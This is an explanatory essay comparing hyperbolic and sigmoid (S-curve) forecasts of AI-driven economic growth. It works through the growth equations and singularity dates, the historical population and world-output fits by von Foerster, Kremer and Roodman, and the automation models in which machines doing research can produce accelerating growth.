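# Hyperbolic and sigmoid forecasts of AI-driven economic growth, and the evidence that would tell them apart

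## What do hyperbolic and sigmoid growth mean for an economy?

Hyperbolic and sigmoid growth are two mathematical patterns that economists and AI researchers use to describe how AI might affect the world economy. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, so growth keeps accelerating. In sigmoid growth, named for its S-shaped graph, growth accelerates at first, then slows until the economy levels off. Both differ from exponential growth, in which the economy grows at a constant percentage rate. Exponential growth describes the richest economies of the past 150 years fairly well. Wynne and Derr, in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, estimate that US output per person has grown about 1.9% a year since 1870, a period that included two world wars, the Great Depression and the spread of electricity and computers.

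AI might break with that record because it could do the work of people, including those who develop new technology. In rich countries, a larger economy no longer leads to a larger population, but it can pay for more AI systems. These produce more output and more ideas, and the extra income pays for still more AI systems. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, treats this loop as a main reason to take accelerating growth seriously. Sceptics reply that some work will be hard to automate and will limit growth in the rest of the economy, so AI will bring a one-time gain, even if a large one. The terms need defining before the two views can be compared, because "sigmoid" in particular covers several largely unrelated claims.

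### The basic economic terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a year, and gross world product (GWP) is the total for all countries. Growth here means real growth, which is growth in quantities with price changes removed. Trammell (2025) explains in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* that statisticians compute it by averaging the growth rates of all goods, weighted by each good's share of spending. So a product that accounts for 1% of spending adds only about one percentage point to GDP growth in a year when its quantity doubles.

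Output can rise because an economy uses more labour and capital (machines, buildings, software), or because it produces more with the same amount of each. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and economists use it as a rough measure of technology. TFP is a multiplier in the standard equation, so doubling it with the same labour and capital doubles output.

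The labour share is the fraction of national income that workers receive as wages. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of capital. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts the US labour share at 60% today. A roughly constant labour share and a roughly constant growth rate are the two "Kaldor facts", named after the economist Nicholas Kaldor. Economists developed most growth theory of the past seventy years to try to explain them.

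The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input or task replaces another. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) defines it as the percentage by which buyers increase their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, since nobody buys an extra left shoe because left shoes have become cheaper. When σ is below 1, an input that becomes abundant takes a shrinking share of total spending, and the inputs that remain scarce limit total output. As food became plentiful, for example, people spent a smaller share of their income on it. Korinek and colleagues assume a σ of 0.5 between the tasks that make up the economy, though they note that published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Much of the later argument depends on σ, because it determines how readily cheap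 machine labour can replace scarce human labour.

A level effect is a one-off gain in output, after which growth returns to its earlier rate. Suppose every office in a country adopts a tool that lets the same staff do 10% more. Growth is higher while the tool spreads. Once every office has it, output stays 10% above its old path but grows at the earlier rate.

### Three growth equations

Y is output, and g is its percentage growth rate at a given moment. Three textbook growth patterns differ only in how g changes as Y rises.

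Exponential growth keeps it fixed:

g = constant

At 2% a year, output doubles about every 35 years, and the tenth doubling takes exactly as long as the first.

Hyperbolic growth makes it a rising power of output:

g = cY^ε, with ε greater than 0

Here c is a constant and ε is the feedback exponent. With ε = 1, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate. With ε = 0.5, doubling the economy raises its growth rate by about 41%. With ε = 0, there is no feedback and growth is exponential. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this family to world population. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) write the same relation as a yearly increase in output proportional to output raised to a power above 1, which is 1 + ε in the notation here. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the same mathematics to the capability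 of AI systems instead of GDP.

Logistic growth, the standard sigmoid, makes g fall as output approaches a ceiling K:

g = r(1 − Y/K)

The constant r is the rate at which the economy would grow if there were no ceiling. Ord obtains this equation by subtracting a damping term from exponential growth. The term is negligible while Y is small and cancels growth when Y reaches K.

On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls from the very start, even though the graph steepens at first and so looks like acceleration. The graph steepens because the absolute amount that the economy adds each year rises until the inflection point, where output is half the ceiling and g has dropped to half of r. An economy that grows at 2% today and has a ceiling ten times its present size needs about 99 years to reach the halfway mark, five times today's output, and by then it is growing at 1.1%. Reaching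 the same output takes 80 years with steady 2% growth and 40 years on a hyperbola with ε = 1.

### Where the singularity comes from

The hyperbolic equation has a peculiar consequence, and its derivation takes only a few lines. Since g is proportional to Y^ε, the growth rate itself grows at ε times the rate of output, that is, at εg. Calculus turns this into a simpler statement about the reciprocal 1/g: it falls by ε every year. Starting from a growth rate g₀,

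1/g(t) = 1/g₀ − εt

and turning both sides upside down gives

g(t) = g₀ / (1 − εg₀t)

The denominator reaches zero when t = 1/(εg₀). At that date, the growth rate and output both become infinite in the equation. The word "singularity" refers only to this mathematical result.

With g₀ = 2% and ε = 1, the reciprocal of the growth rate starts at 50 and falls by 1 every year. In year 10 it is 40, so growth is 2.5%. Growth reaches 4% in year 25, 10% in year 40 and 20% in year 45, and the singularity falls in year 50. Output takes 25 years to double the first time, then 12.5 years, then 6.25. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit within 50 years. The date of the singularity is very sensitive to the feedback exponent ε. It moves to year 100 with ε = 0.5 and to year 200 with ε = 0.25.

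Growth can keep accelerating while output stays finite at every date. Trammell and Korinek, following earlier work by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, call this a "Type I" explosion if the growth rate rises without bound. In a "Type II" explosion, output reaches infinity at a finite date.

### A hyperbola beside an S-curve

The comparison case is an economy that grows at a steady 2% a year and also gets a one-off 30% gain in output from AI, which arrives along an S-curve. Half the gain has arrived by year 10, and the curve's steepness is 0.5 a year, so about 85% of the gain arrives between year 5 and year 15. Output is the 2% trend multiplied by 1 + 0.3/(1 + e^(−0.5(t − 10))). The table shows this path beside the hyperbola, with output as a multiple of its starting level.

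| Year | Growth, hyperbola | Output, hyperbola | Growth, S-curve gain | Output, S-curve gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 1.00 | 2.1% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 1.11 | 3.0% | 1.13 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 1.25 | 5.3% | 1.40 |
| 15 | 2.9% | 1.43 | 2.8% | 1.72 |
| 25 | 4.0% | 2.00 | 2.0% | 2.14 |
| 40 | 10.0% | 5.00 | 2.0% | 2.89 |
| 45 | 20.0% | 10.00 | 2.0% | 3.19 |

The S-curve economy grows much faster at first. Its growth peaks near 5.3% in year 10, when growth on the hyperbolic path has risen by only half a percentage point, a change that an ordinary business cycle would hide. The S-curve economy grows faster for about 15 years and stays richer until year 28, after which the hyperbolic economy pulls far ahead. Growth over a decade or so is therefore weak evidence about which path an economy is on, since rapid growth does little to support a hyperbola and slow growth does little to rule one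 out.

These numbers are illustrative, and a weaker S-curve or a larger ε would bring the crossover forward. But the S-curve would generally still lead at first, because a one-off gain can arrive as fast as firms adopt the technology, while a hyperbola that starts from 2% growth with a modest feedback exponent builds up slowly.

### Three claims that share the name "sigmoid"

In the table's S-curve, the ratio of output to its old trend levels off, but output itself keeps growing at 2% forever. People who forecast a "sigmoid" may mean this, or that output stops growing, or that the growth rate rises and then settles, depending on which quantity they expect to follow the S-curve.

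If GDP itself follows the logistic equation, output levels off at a ceiling K. Over a long enough horizon this is hard to dispute, and Trammell and Korinek point out that basic physics rules out eternal exponential growth just as it rules out a singularity. But economists don't usually have such a ceiling in mind when they forecast what AI will do in the coming decades. The closest forecast in this literature is stagnation, which Davidson considers highly plausible this century. His reason is that slower population growth means slower growth in the number of researchers while new ideas get harder to find, which doesn't involve a ceiling on output.

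If the ratio of output to its earlier trend follows the S-curve, AI has a level effect. Many economists hold some version of this view. Wynne and Derr consider it a reasonable scenario that AI adds 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade, which would compound to about 3% and leave the average American a few thousand dollars a year better off in 2050. They also accept that AI might raise the growth rate for longer if it speeds up discovery. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) similarly describes Daron Acemoglu's estimate for generative AI as a modest gain in TFP and GDP over ten years.

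Faster research can also end in a level effect. Korinek and colleagues use a model in which ideas get harder to find as technology advances, so steady growth requires ever more research. A single jump in research effort then permanently raises the stock of ideas but leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. A level effect can still be large. In their most extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI, and the economy is growing at 15% a year. Their model stops in 2030 and leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, so no choice of inputs can make it produce a singularity. Its small research effects are therefore not evidence that hyperbolic growth is impossible, and Korinek and colleagues call them a likely lower bound.

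The remaining possibility is that the growth rate itself follows a sigmoid, climbing from one constant to a higher one and staying there. The Industrial Revolution is a precedent, having lifted world growth from near zero to something over 2% a year. In a later version of their survey, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) show how AI could do it again. Suppose machines can do everything that workers do, including building more machines, but the machines themselves never improve. Ignoring wear and tear, growth then settles at the share of output that people save multiplied by the output that each unit of capital yields in a year. If people save 20% and a unit of capital yields half its own value each year, the economy grows at 10% a year indefinitely. The growth rate levels off, but output keeps growing and eventually far exceeds what any level effect would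 produce.

Most forecasters who expect something like this expect a much smaller step. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked economists about a "rapid" scenario in which AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. They gave it a 14% chance of being the closest match to reality, and their median forecast under it was US growth of 3.3% in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). The growth rate would rise and then nearly level off. By 2050 the economy would be 25% larger than under the survey's ordinary forecast of 2.5% growth. A level effect of 25% would give the same GDP that year, but the gap would then stay at 25%, whereas a higher growth rate would keep widening it.

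Economists mostly argue for a level effect or a somewhat higher growth rate, often without saying which. In its *AI and Growth* polls, the Kent Clark Center asked leading economists whether AI would substantially increase growth in real income per person in the US and Western Europe over the next ten years. Weighted by confidence, 46% of the US panel and 44% of the European panel agreed, and nearly all the rest were uncertain. Both effects would look like faster growth over ten years, so agreement doesn't show which one an economist expects.

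### Explosive growth, and how far output rises before the bend

"Explosive growth" refers to how fast an economy grows, whether or not the curve is hyperbolic. Davidson sets the threshold at growth in gross world product of more than 30% a year, roughly ten times today's rate. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same figure but require output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a war or a pandemic does not count. At 30% a year, the world economy doubles every 2.6 years and grows almost fourteenfold in a decade, whereas at 3% it doubles every 23 years and grows by about a third in a decade.

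An economy can pass the 30% threshold without growing hyperbolically. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth settles at a constant rate above 30% even in a model with no technological progress, provided that an AI system able to replace a worker is cheap enough to build. Hyperbolic growth can also stay far below the threshold for most of its course. The hyperbola in the table passes 30% only in year 47, when output is fifteen times its starting level and the singularity is three years away.

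Hardly anyone expects the equation to hold through those last three years. Ord doubts that any researcher in the field believes a singularity will happen. Trammell and Korinek think the realistic possibility is growth that resembles an explosion for some time, until land, energy or some other limit slows it. A hyperbola can describe the early part of a larger S-curve, just as an exponential describes the growth of bacteria in a dish well until they run short of food.

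A small change to the equation shows what then remains in dispute. Take the hyperbola with ε = 1 and damp it with the same factor that the logistic uses:

g = cY(1 − Y/K)

The growth rate now climbs with output, peaks when output is half the ceiling, and then falls to zero. If c is set so that growth starts at about 2%, a ceiling of ten times today's output gives a peak growth rate of 5%. A ceiling of 60 times gives 30%, just enough to reach the explosive threshold, and a ceiling of 100 times gives 50%. All of these curves are sigmoid, but a low ceiling allows only a couple of decades of strong growth rather than an explosion. Yet when output has doubled from today's level, the economy is growing at 3.2% with the tenfold ceiling and 3.9% with the 100-fold ceiling.

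Ord expects the bend to come in two stages, at least for AI capability. Each AI system takes some time to help build its successor, and he thinks it very unlikely that this time can shrink to zero. The growth rate would therefore rise to a maximum and stay there, leaving capability growing exponentially but faster than before. Capability itself would approach a ceiling only later. The growth rate would follow an S-curve first and the level of capability would follow one afterwards, so two of the "sigmoid" claims would be true in turn, after a period of accelerating growth.

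The height of the ceiling on output is an empirical question, but physical resources alone do not put it near today's level. Trammell and Korinek note that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth, and that natural resources account for under 5% of income. Someone who expects growth to slow early needs to identify a limit that takes effect sooner, such as work that machines cannot do or research that keeps getting harder.

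## Has the world economy grown hyperbolically before?

World population grew roughly hyperbolically for about two thousand years, until around 1970. Most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800, so for most of that time the world economy grew only about as fast as its population. The population record is therefore the best historical example of hyperbolic growth. It also shows that extrapolating such growth can fail, because a forecast that extended the curve past 1970 turned out to be wrong.

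### The doomsday formula

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the logistic curve, which biologists had fitted to populations that compete for food and space, such as fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes. The three researchers, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, argued that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate. More people might then make everyone more productive. They let the population growth rate rise as a power of population and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population between the year 0 and 1958:

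N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. Since the exponent is almost 1, population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026, so it doubles each time that number halves. The feedback exponent ε is 1/0.99, or about 1.01. The formula reaches infinity at 2026.87, or Friday, 13 November 2026, with a stated error of ±5.5 years. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence of his day, and Napoleon to within 30.

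The table compares the formula's mid-year values with actual population. The actual figures up to 1990 come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the later ones are rounded United Nations estimates. The growth rates are yearly averages for the decade after each date.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth, formula | Growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
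| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 9.4% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | – | – |

World population exceeded the formula's predictions for more than thirty years. Willms pointed out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still higher in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. It fell below the predictions soon afterwards. The formula gives about 480 billion people for mid-2026, compared with an actual population of a little over 8 billion.

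The population growth rate diverged from the hyperbolic formula about twenty years before total population did. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an essay for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2020) reports that population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Comparing only population totals with the formula in 1985 would have missed 17 years of slowing growth, because the world still had more people than the formula predicted.

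### How more people produced more ideas

Von Foerster and colleagues had no economic model to explain their curve. Kremer, an economist, supplied one by combining Thomas Malthus's argument that the food supply limits population with Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon's argument that a larger population contains more potential inventors.

In Kremer's simplest model, each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. An invention costs the same whether a hundred people use it or a million do, so everyone benefits from every idea. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many ideas, and technology improves at twice the percentage rate. With P for population, A for the level of technology and h for the inventiveness of the average person,

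growth rate of A = hP

Better technology, such as a new plough or crop, then raises the amount of food that the same land yields. Incomes rise above subsistence, more children survive, and population grows until the extra mouths have pushed income per person back down. How many extra people a given improvement can support depends on how quickly crowding reduces the output of each additional worker. Kremer suggests that land receives at most about a third of output in a farming economy. At that value, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports 3% more people, which gives

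growth rate of P = 3hP

This is the hyperbolic equation with ε = 1. The larger population then invents faster and the loop starts again.

The feedback between population and technology still produces hyperbolic growth even if new ideas become harder to find. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the same number of inventors produces ever slower percentage growth. Kremer shows that the population growth rate then rises with population to the power of about two-thirds. The hyperbola is weaker but still reaches infinity at a finite date, because each improvement in technology still adds inventors.

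Kremer tested the model on 37 intervals between one million BC and 1990. Annual population growth was roughly half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. When he estimated the exponent instead of fixing it at 1, he got values between 0.9 and 1.4, depending on how he weighted the periods and whether he ended the sample in 1960 or 1980.

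Kremer also found something like a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If population drives invention, the regions with more land, and so more people at the start, should have progressed faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania, whose people lacked boomerangs and bone needles. The inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the probability of this order arising by chance at 1 in 120. But that figure depends on every ranking being equally likely beforehand, and the sample is only five regions, which also differed in climate and land quality. His simple model also badly underestimates population density in the Americas, predicting 0.06 people per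 square kilometre in 1500 against an estimated 0.36.

### How rising incomes broke the loop

Kremer's full model also explains why hyperbolic growth ended. Invention speeds up as population grows, but people can only reproduce so fast. Eventually technology raises output faster than births can raise population, and income per person starts to rise for good. Above some level of income, people have fewer children, partly because higher wages mean parents give up more pay for each hour they spend on childcare, and partly because they invest more in educating each child. Demographers call the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition. Women worldwide had an average of 5 children in the early 1950s and about 2.5 by the late 2010s.

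The link from output to population therefore changed sign, since richer countries now tend to have lower fertility. Population growth slowed while food and income per person were increasing, whereas von Foerster and colleagues had expected people to keep multiplying until they ran out of room. No one could have predicted this slowdown from two thousand years of population totals alone.

The same inventive process can produce steady growth once population stops responding to output. Kremer, building on work by Charles Jones, gives an example in which ideas get harder to find but a larger population makes each researcher somewhat more productive. If population follows the food supply, its growth rate is proportional to its size, as in the simple model. If population instead grows at a fixed 1% a year, technology improves at a constant 2% a year. One equation can describe both hyperbolic growth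 in the past and steady growth today, but Kremer chose its two free parameters to match those two facts, so the example doesn't test the model.

Steady growth in the richest countries, which are at the technological frontier, remains hard to explain. According to Kremer, growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century, but it did not accelerate comparably in the twentieth. If population growth sustained income growth, US income growth should have slowed considerably, because US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Countries can offset slower population growth by moving a larger share of workers into research, but that share cannot rise forever.

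*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), the technical paper behind Roodman's essay, shows that growth in standard models almost never settles at a constant positive rate if population, capital and technology all depend on output. Instead, it accelerates or collapses. Economists get steady growth by assuming that something, usually population or technology, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. Roodman concludes that the past two centuries of steady growth could be a temporary departure from acceleration. His argument requires population to respond positively to output, but since the 1960s the response has been negative.

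### A singularity date for world output

World output did not slow as much as population did, because income per person kept rising and poorer countries such as China caught up with richer ones. Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model to gross world product from 10,000 BC to 2019. He also allowed for luck:

g = sY^ε + δ + random shocks

The constant s measures how strongly output feeds back into growth, and δ represents steady losses from depreciation. Shocks have lasting effects in this model, so a single starting point can lead to a range of possible histories. For example, a plague that delays one invention also delays everything that would have followed from it. Roodman chose the parameter values that made each observation most probable given the one before.

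Roodman's preferred estimate of ε is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The median date for the singularity is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and other choices of data give medians between 2041 and 2060. That range reflects imprecision in the estimated parameters but not the possibility that the equation is wrong. Roodman does not expect infinite output. He reads the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and might take off, most plausibly because of AI, or might collapse. In one of his simulations, growth uses up natural resources, and output falls to zero just as it begins to explode.

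The fitted curve tracks the level of output well, but its errors form a pattern. Roodman repeatedly fitted the model to the data before a given date and compared the next observation with the model's forecast. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecast distribution, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. The four observations since 1990 were all low. If the equation were right, the high and low observations would be scattered at random.

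A smooth hyperbola with ε = 0.55 grows at about 6.5% a year when it is 28 years from its singularity. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of 3.7% a year. In 2019 the world economy was close to the size predicted by Roodman's curve but was growing at little more than half the predicted rate. Similarly, world population in the 1980s was larger than the doomsday formula predicted but was growing more slowly. The median singularity date from Roodman's model has also moved later, from 2031 using data up to 2000 to 2047 using data up to 2019.

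The choice of starting date matters even more. If Roodman starts the series in 10,000 BC, the fitted model makes an eventual takeoff almost certain from the outset, but if he starts it in one million BC, the chance is only about 2%. He prefers the later start partly because language evolved between those dates and changed how ideas spread. That reason is sensible, but it implies that at least one change in human history was too big for a single equation to cover.

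### A smooth curve or a staircase?

In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998, revised until 2000), the economist Robin Hanson describes the same history as a series of modes, each with its own exponential growth rate. World output grew very slowly while people lived by hunting, faster under farming, and faster still under industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each mode, about a hundred times faster than in the one before. Hanson thought this "weakly suggests" that a new mode might begin within a century, with output doubling in days.

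Over a long enough period, Hanson's staircase of growth rates looks like a hyperbola. If the growth rate rises a hundredfold each time output rises 300-fold, the steps follow a hyperbola with ε of about 0.8. Between steps, however, Hanson's growth rate stays constant, while a hyperbola's keeps rising.

The farming era should show which is closer to the truth. In Kremer's table, population grew by an average of 0.066% a year from 4000 BC to 1000 BC and 0.086% a year from 1000 BC to AD 1500. Typical population was about eight times larger in the later period, so the growth rate should have risen eightfold with ε = 1 and tripled with Roodman's 0.55. It rose by less than a third. The later period included the Black Death and the Mongol conquests, and Kremer argues that such shocks hide the trend over short periods. But these figures cover 5,500 years, and they look more like a mode with a nearly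 constant growth rate.

In his 2020 critique of the hyperbolic account, Ben Garfinkel also objects that a few jumps may fit the record as well as a smooth curve does. Kremer himself found no significant break at the Industrial Revolution in his full sample, but found one when he ended the sample in 1960. More recent work on productivity also supports jumps. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that total factor productivity rises by roughly equal absolute amounts each year, and that the size of those amounts has increased only occasionally, around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, also find that growth is additive, and that professional forecasts fit this pattern too. Equal yearly amounts mean a slowly falling percentage growth rate, which is further from a hyperbola than steady exponential growth is.

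All of this depends on data that are partly guesswork. Roodman's figure for world output in 10,000 BC, $1.6 billion, is four million people multiplied by $400 each, an estimate of bare subsistence. Hanson (2000) used estimates by the economic historian Brad De Long, who inferred incomes back to one million BC from the relationship between income per person and population growth between about 1850 and 1950. The population figures are uncertain too. Kremer and Roodman took most of their numbers before 1900 from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." For the year 1, the doomsday formula implies a population of 95 million, while Kremer's table has 170 million.

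The data sets are also not independent of one another. Angus Maddison's widely used estimates draw heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the period before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023).

Random errors in the population estimates, however, would weaken Kremer's evidence for hyperbolic growth. If the estimate for one year is too low, growth from that year to the next will look too fast, and low population will appear to go with rapid growth. When Roodman scaled his ancient figures up and down by the full margin of uncertainty, the median singularity date moved only between 2043 and 2050. The long-run acceleration is therefore fairly secure, but the shape of the path between the hunting era and the present is less certain, because smooth interpolation between a few uncertain points can easily hide a jump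 or create a gradual rise.

### Could AI restart the loop?

The historical record is strong evidence against assuming that today's growth rate is permanent. Population growth averaged less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC and reached 2% in the 1960s, and no single exponential comes close to fitting that. The record is much weaker evidence for any particular date of explosive growth. Two hyperbolic extrapolations, one of population and one of output, are now old enough to test, and growth has fallen short of both.

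Slow growth in recent decades is evidence against the idea that the world is already on a smooth hyperbola a few decades from its singularity. It is weak evidence about whether a new growth mode of the kind Hanson describes is coming, because in his account the growth rate stays steady until the next mode takes over. This also makes his forecast hard to check in advance. Hanson (1998) suggested in *Long-Run Growth Trends* that the next mode might arrive within about 50 years, with output doubling every one month to four years, but he was generalising from very few transitions.

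A forecast that AI will bring hyperbolic growth needs a causal argument as well as a fitted curve. Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that the singularity predicted by the doomsday formula did not happen because a richer world stopped turning its extra output into extra people, and so into extra researchers. AI could restore that link by turning money directly into researchers, and new copies of an AI system would not need twenty years to mature. Davidson's case for accelerating growth relies on the same feedback loop.

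This answers the objection that the loop has been broken for decades, if AI systems can do what the extra people did. In Kremer's model, people supplied both the labour and the inventions. Since the Industrial Revolution, machines have multiplied along with output and supplied more and more of the labour, but they have not invented anything, and growth in the richest countries has stayed near 2% a year. If AI systems only add to the stock of useful machinery, the past two centuries are a better guide to their effect than the previous ten thousand years. The older pattern becomes relevant again only to the extent that AI takes over invention.

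## How could automation make output grow hyperbolically?

Economists who study AI and growth usually start with a model economy in which people and machines work together, then let machines take over more of the work. If machines take over the production of goods and services, growth can settle at a much higher rate, but it stays exponential. If they also take over research, growth can become hyperbolic, because more machines then improve technology faster, which raises output and allows still more machines to be built. Whether this happens depends mainly on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

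### Why more machines are not enough

The standard equation for output is

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

K is capital, L is labour and A is total factor productivity, the measure of technology. The exponent α is capital's share of income, which is 0.4 if workers receive 60%. If firms double their machines while the workforce stays the same, output rises by 32% (2^0.4 ≈ 1.32), because each machine has half as many workers.

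These diminishing returns eventually stop growth. Suppose people invest 20% of output and 5% of machines wear out each year. Output grows more slowly than the stock of machines, so replacements take up a growing share of investment. Once the machines are worth four years' output, replacements take up all of it.

Better technology restarts growth, and capital magnifies its effect. An improvement in A raises output, some of the extra output pays for new machines, and the new machines raise output further. In the long run, the growth rate of output per worker equals the growth rate of A divided by 1 − α. If A grows 1.2% a year and α is 0.4, output per worker grows 2% a year.

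*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, adds automation to this equation using a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira, in which α is the share of tasks that machines do. With A still growing at 1.2% a year, output per worker grows at 4% a year if machines do 70% of tasks and at 12% if they do 90%. Growth is faster at the higher share but still exponential. The paper notes that the model fits history poorly, because the growth rate and the capital share have both stayed fairly stable through two centuries of automation. One possible reason for this stability, which the paper takes from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, is that people invent new tasks for workers about as fast as machines take over the old ones.

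### When machines do all the production

If machines can do every task, including building more machines, output no longer depends on the number of workers. The equation becomes Y = AK, so twice as many machines produce twice as much, and growth settles at a constant rate.

That rate can exceed 30% a year even without better technology if an AI worker is cheap enough to build. Erdil and Besiroglu start from a rough estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 computations per second. At the chip prices they use, that much computing costs about $15,000, and an economy that invests 20% of its output, as Western countries often have, would grow at about 30% a year. If matching a worker takes ten times as much computing, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to invest all its output to grow as fast. The calculation also leaves out robot bodies, which would raise the cost, but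 chips were halving in price about every two and a half years, which would lower it.

Growth accelerates if the machines also get better. Trammell and Korinek consider the case in which technology improves at a constant rate, however many machines there are. If the economy is growing at 10% a year and machines improve by 2% a year, growth rises to 10.2% the next year and reaches 20% after 35 years. This growth is super-exponential but has no singularity.

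In Trammell and Korinek's model, a fixed supply of land would stop even this acceleration. If land receives 5% of income, roughly the share natural resources receive today, and machines receive the rest, output grows at a constant rate, 20 times as fast as technology improves. If technology improved by 1.2% a year, output would grow by 24% a year.

Trammell and Korinek show that if a robot can do any job at some fixed cost, however high, ordinary growth will eventually raise wages enough to make the robot worth building. Full automation could therefore follow from slow growth as well as from a sudden advance in AI, though this argument doesn't establish when it would happen.

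### When machines also do the research

In the models so far, technology improves at a rate fixed from outside. In practice, people have to do research to improve it, and ideas get harder to find. A common way to write this is

growth rate of A = research input / A^β

where β measures diminishing returns to research and a constant sets the units. With β above zero, a fixed number of researchers produce ever slower growth. A permanent doubling of research input eventually multiplies technology by 2^(1/β). For the US economy as a whole, a common estimate of β is 3.1, so twice as much research eventually improves technology by about 25%.

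Now suppose that machines do all the production and all the research. Doubling the machines doubles output with existing technology. It also doubles research, which eventually improves technology by 25%, so output ends up 2.5 times as large and can pay for 2.5 times as many machines. Economists call this increasing returns to accumulable inputs, meaning inputs that an economy can expand by investing. Output per machine rises as the number of machines grows, so the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. Kremer's model of population has the same structure, with people in place of machines.

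Hyperbolic growth does not require complete automation. Let f be the share of research tasks that machines do, and suppose that technology improves by 1%. Output rises by 1/(1 − α)%, once the economy has bought the extra machines that it can now afford. The number of machines rises by the same percentage, research input rises by f times as much, and technology improves by 1/β times the increase in research. A full trip round the loop turns the original 1% into f/((1 − α)β)%. If the result is larger than the original 1%, each improvement leads to a bigger one. The condition for hyperbolic growth is therefore

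f / ((1 − α)β) > 1

Trammell and Korinek give a version of this condition, as do Aghion and colleagues. Charles Jones, who co-wrote the Aghion chapter, calls the left-hand side the "loop gain" in a note. If machines did half of production and half of research, and β were 0.5, the loop gain would be 2, and the equations would reach a singularity with people still doing half the tasks. If β were 3.1, the same automation would give a loop gain of 0.32, so each improvement would lead to a smaller one and the effect would fade.

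The condition holds, although its original proof in the Aghion chapter contained an error. Philip Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, then published a shorter proof that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro had produced when he asked it to derive the condition. Wear and tear does not change the result, because machines wear out at a constant percentage rate while the growth rate keeps rising.

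Automating research alone would probably not be enough to make the whole economy's output grow hyperbolically. If all research is automated, with α at 0.4 and β at 3.1, the loop gain is 0.54. Machines would also have to take over enough production to raise α above 0.68, a figure that Erdil and Besiroglu reach too. They regard these increasing returns as a relatively strong argument for explosive growth, partly because the same kind of model explains why growth stopped accelerating when population growth slowed.

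Growth can still speed up when the loop gain is below 1. In Trammell and Korinek's version, technology improves a third as fast as the population grows before machines take over research, and half as fast as the population grows afterwards. During the transition, it could improve much faster than either rate. They estimate that with software as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity had been doubling every ten months. Such a surge would end if people still had to do the other work, but the virtual researchers might first discover how to automate it too.

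Estimates of β from human research may be too high for AI. An expanding human research workforce has to recruit less able people, whereas an AI workforce can grow by copying its best researcher. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu that corrects for this decline in ability and implies a β of about 1.7 instead of 3. With that β and an α of 0.4, automating all research would give a loop gain of almost exactly 1. AI researchers might also divide up a problem more efficiently than people, who can share their thoughts only by talking and writing.

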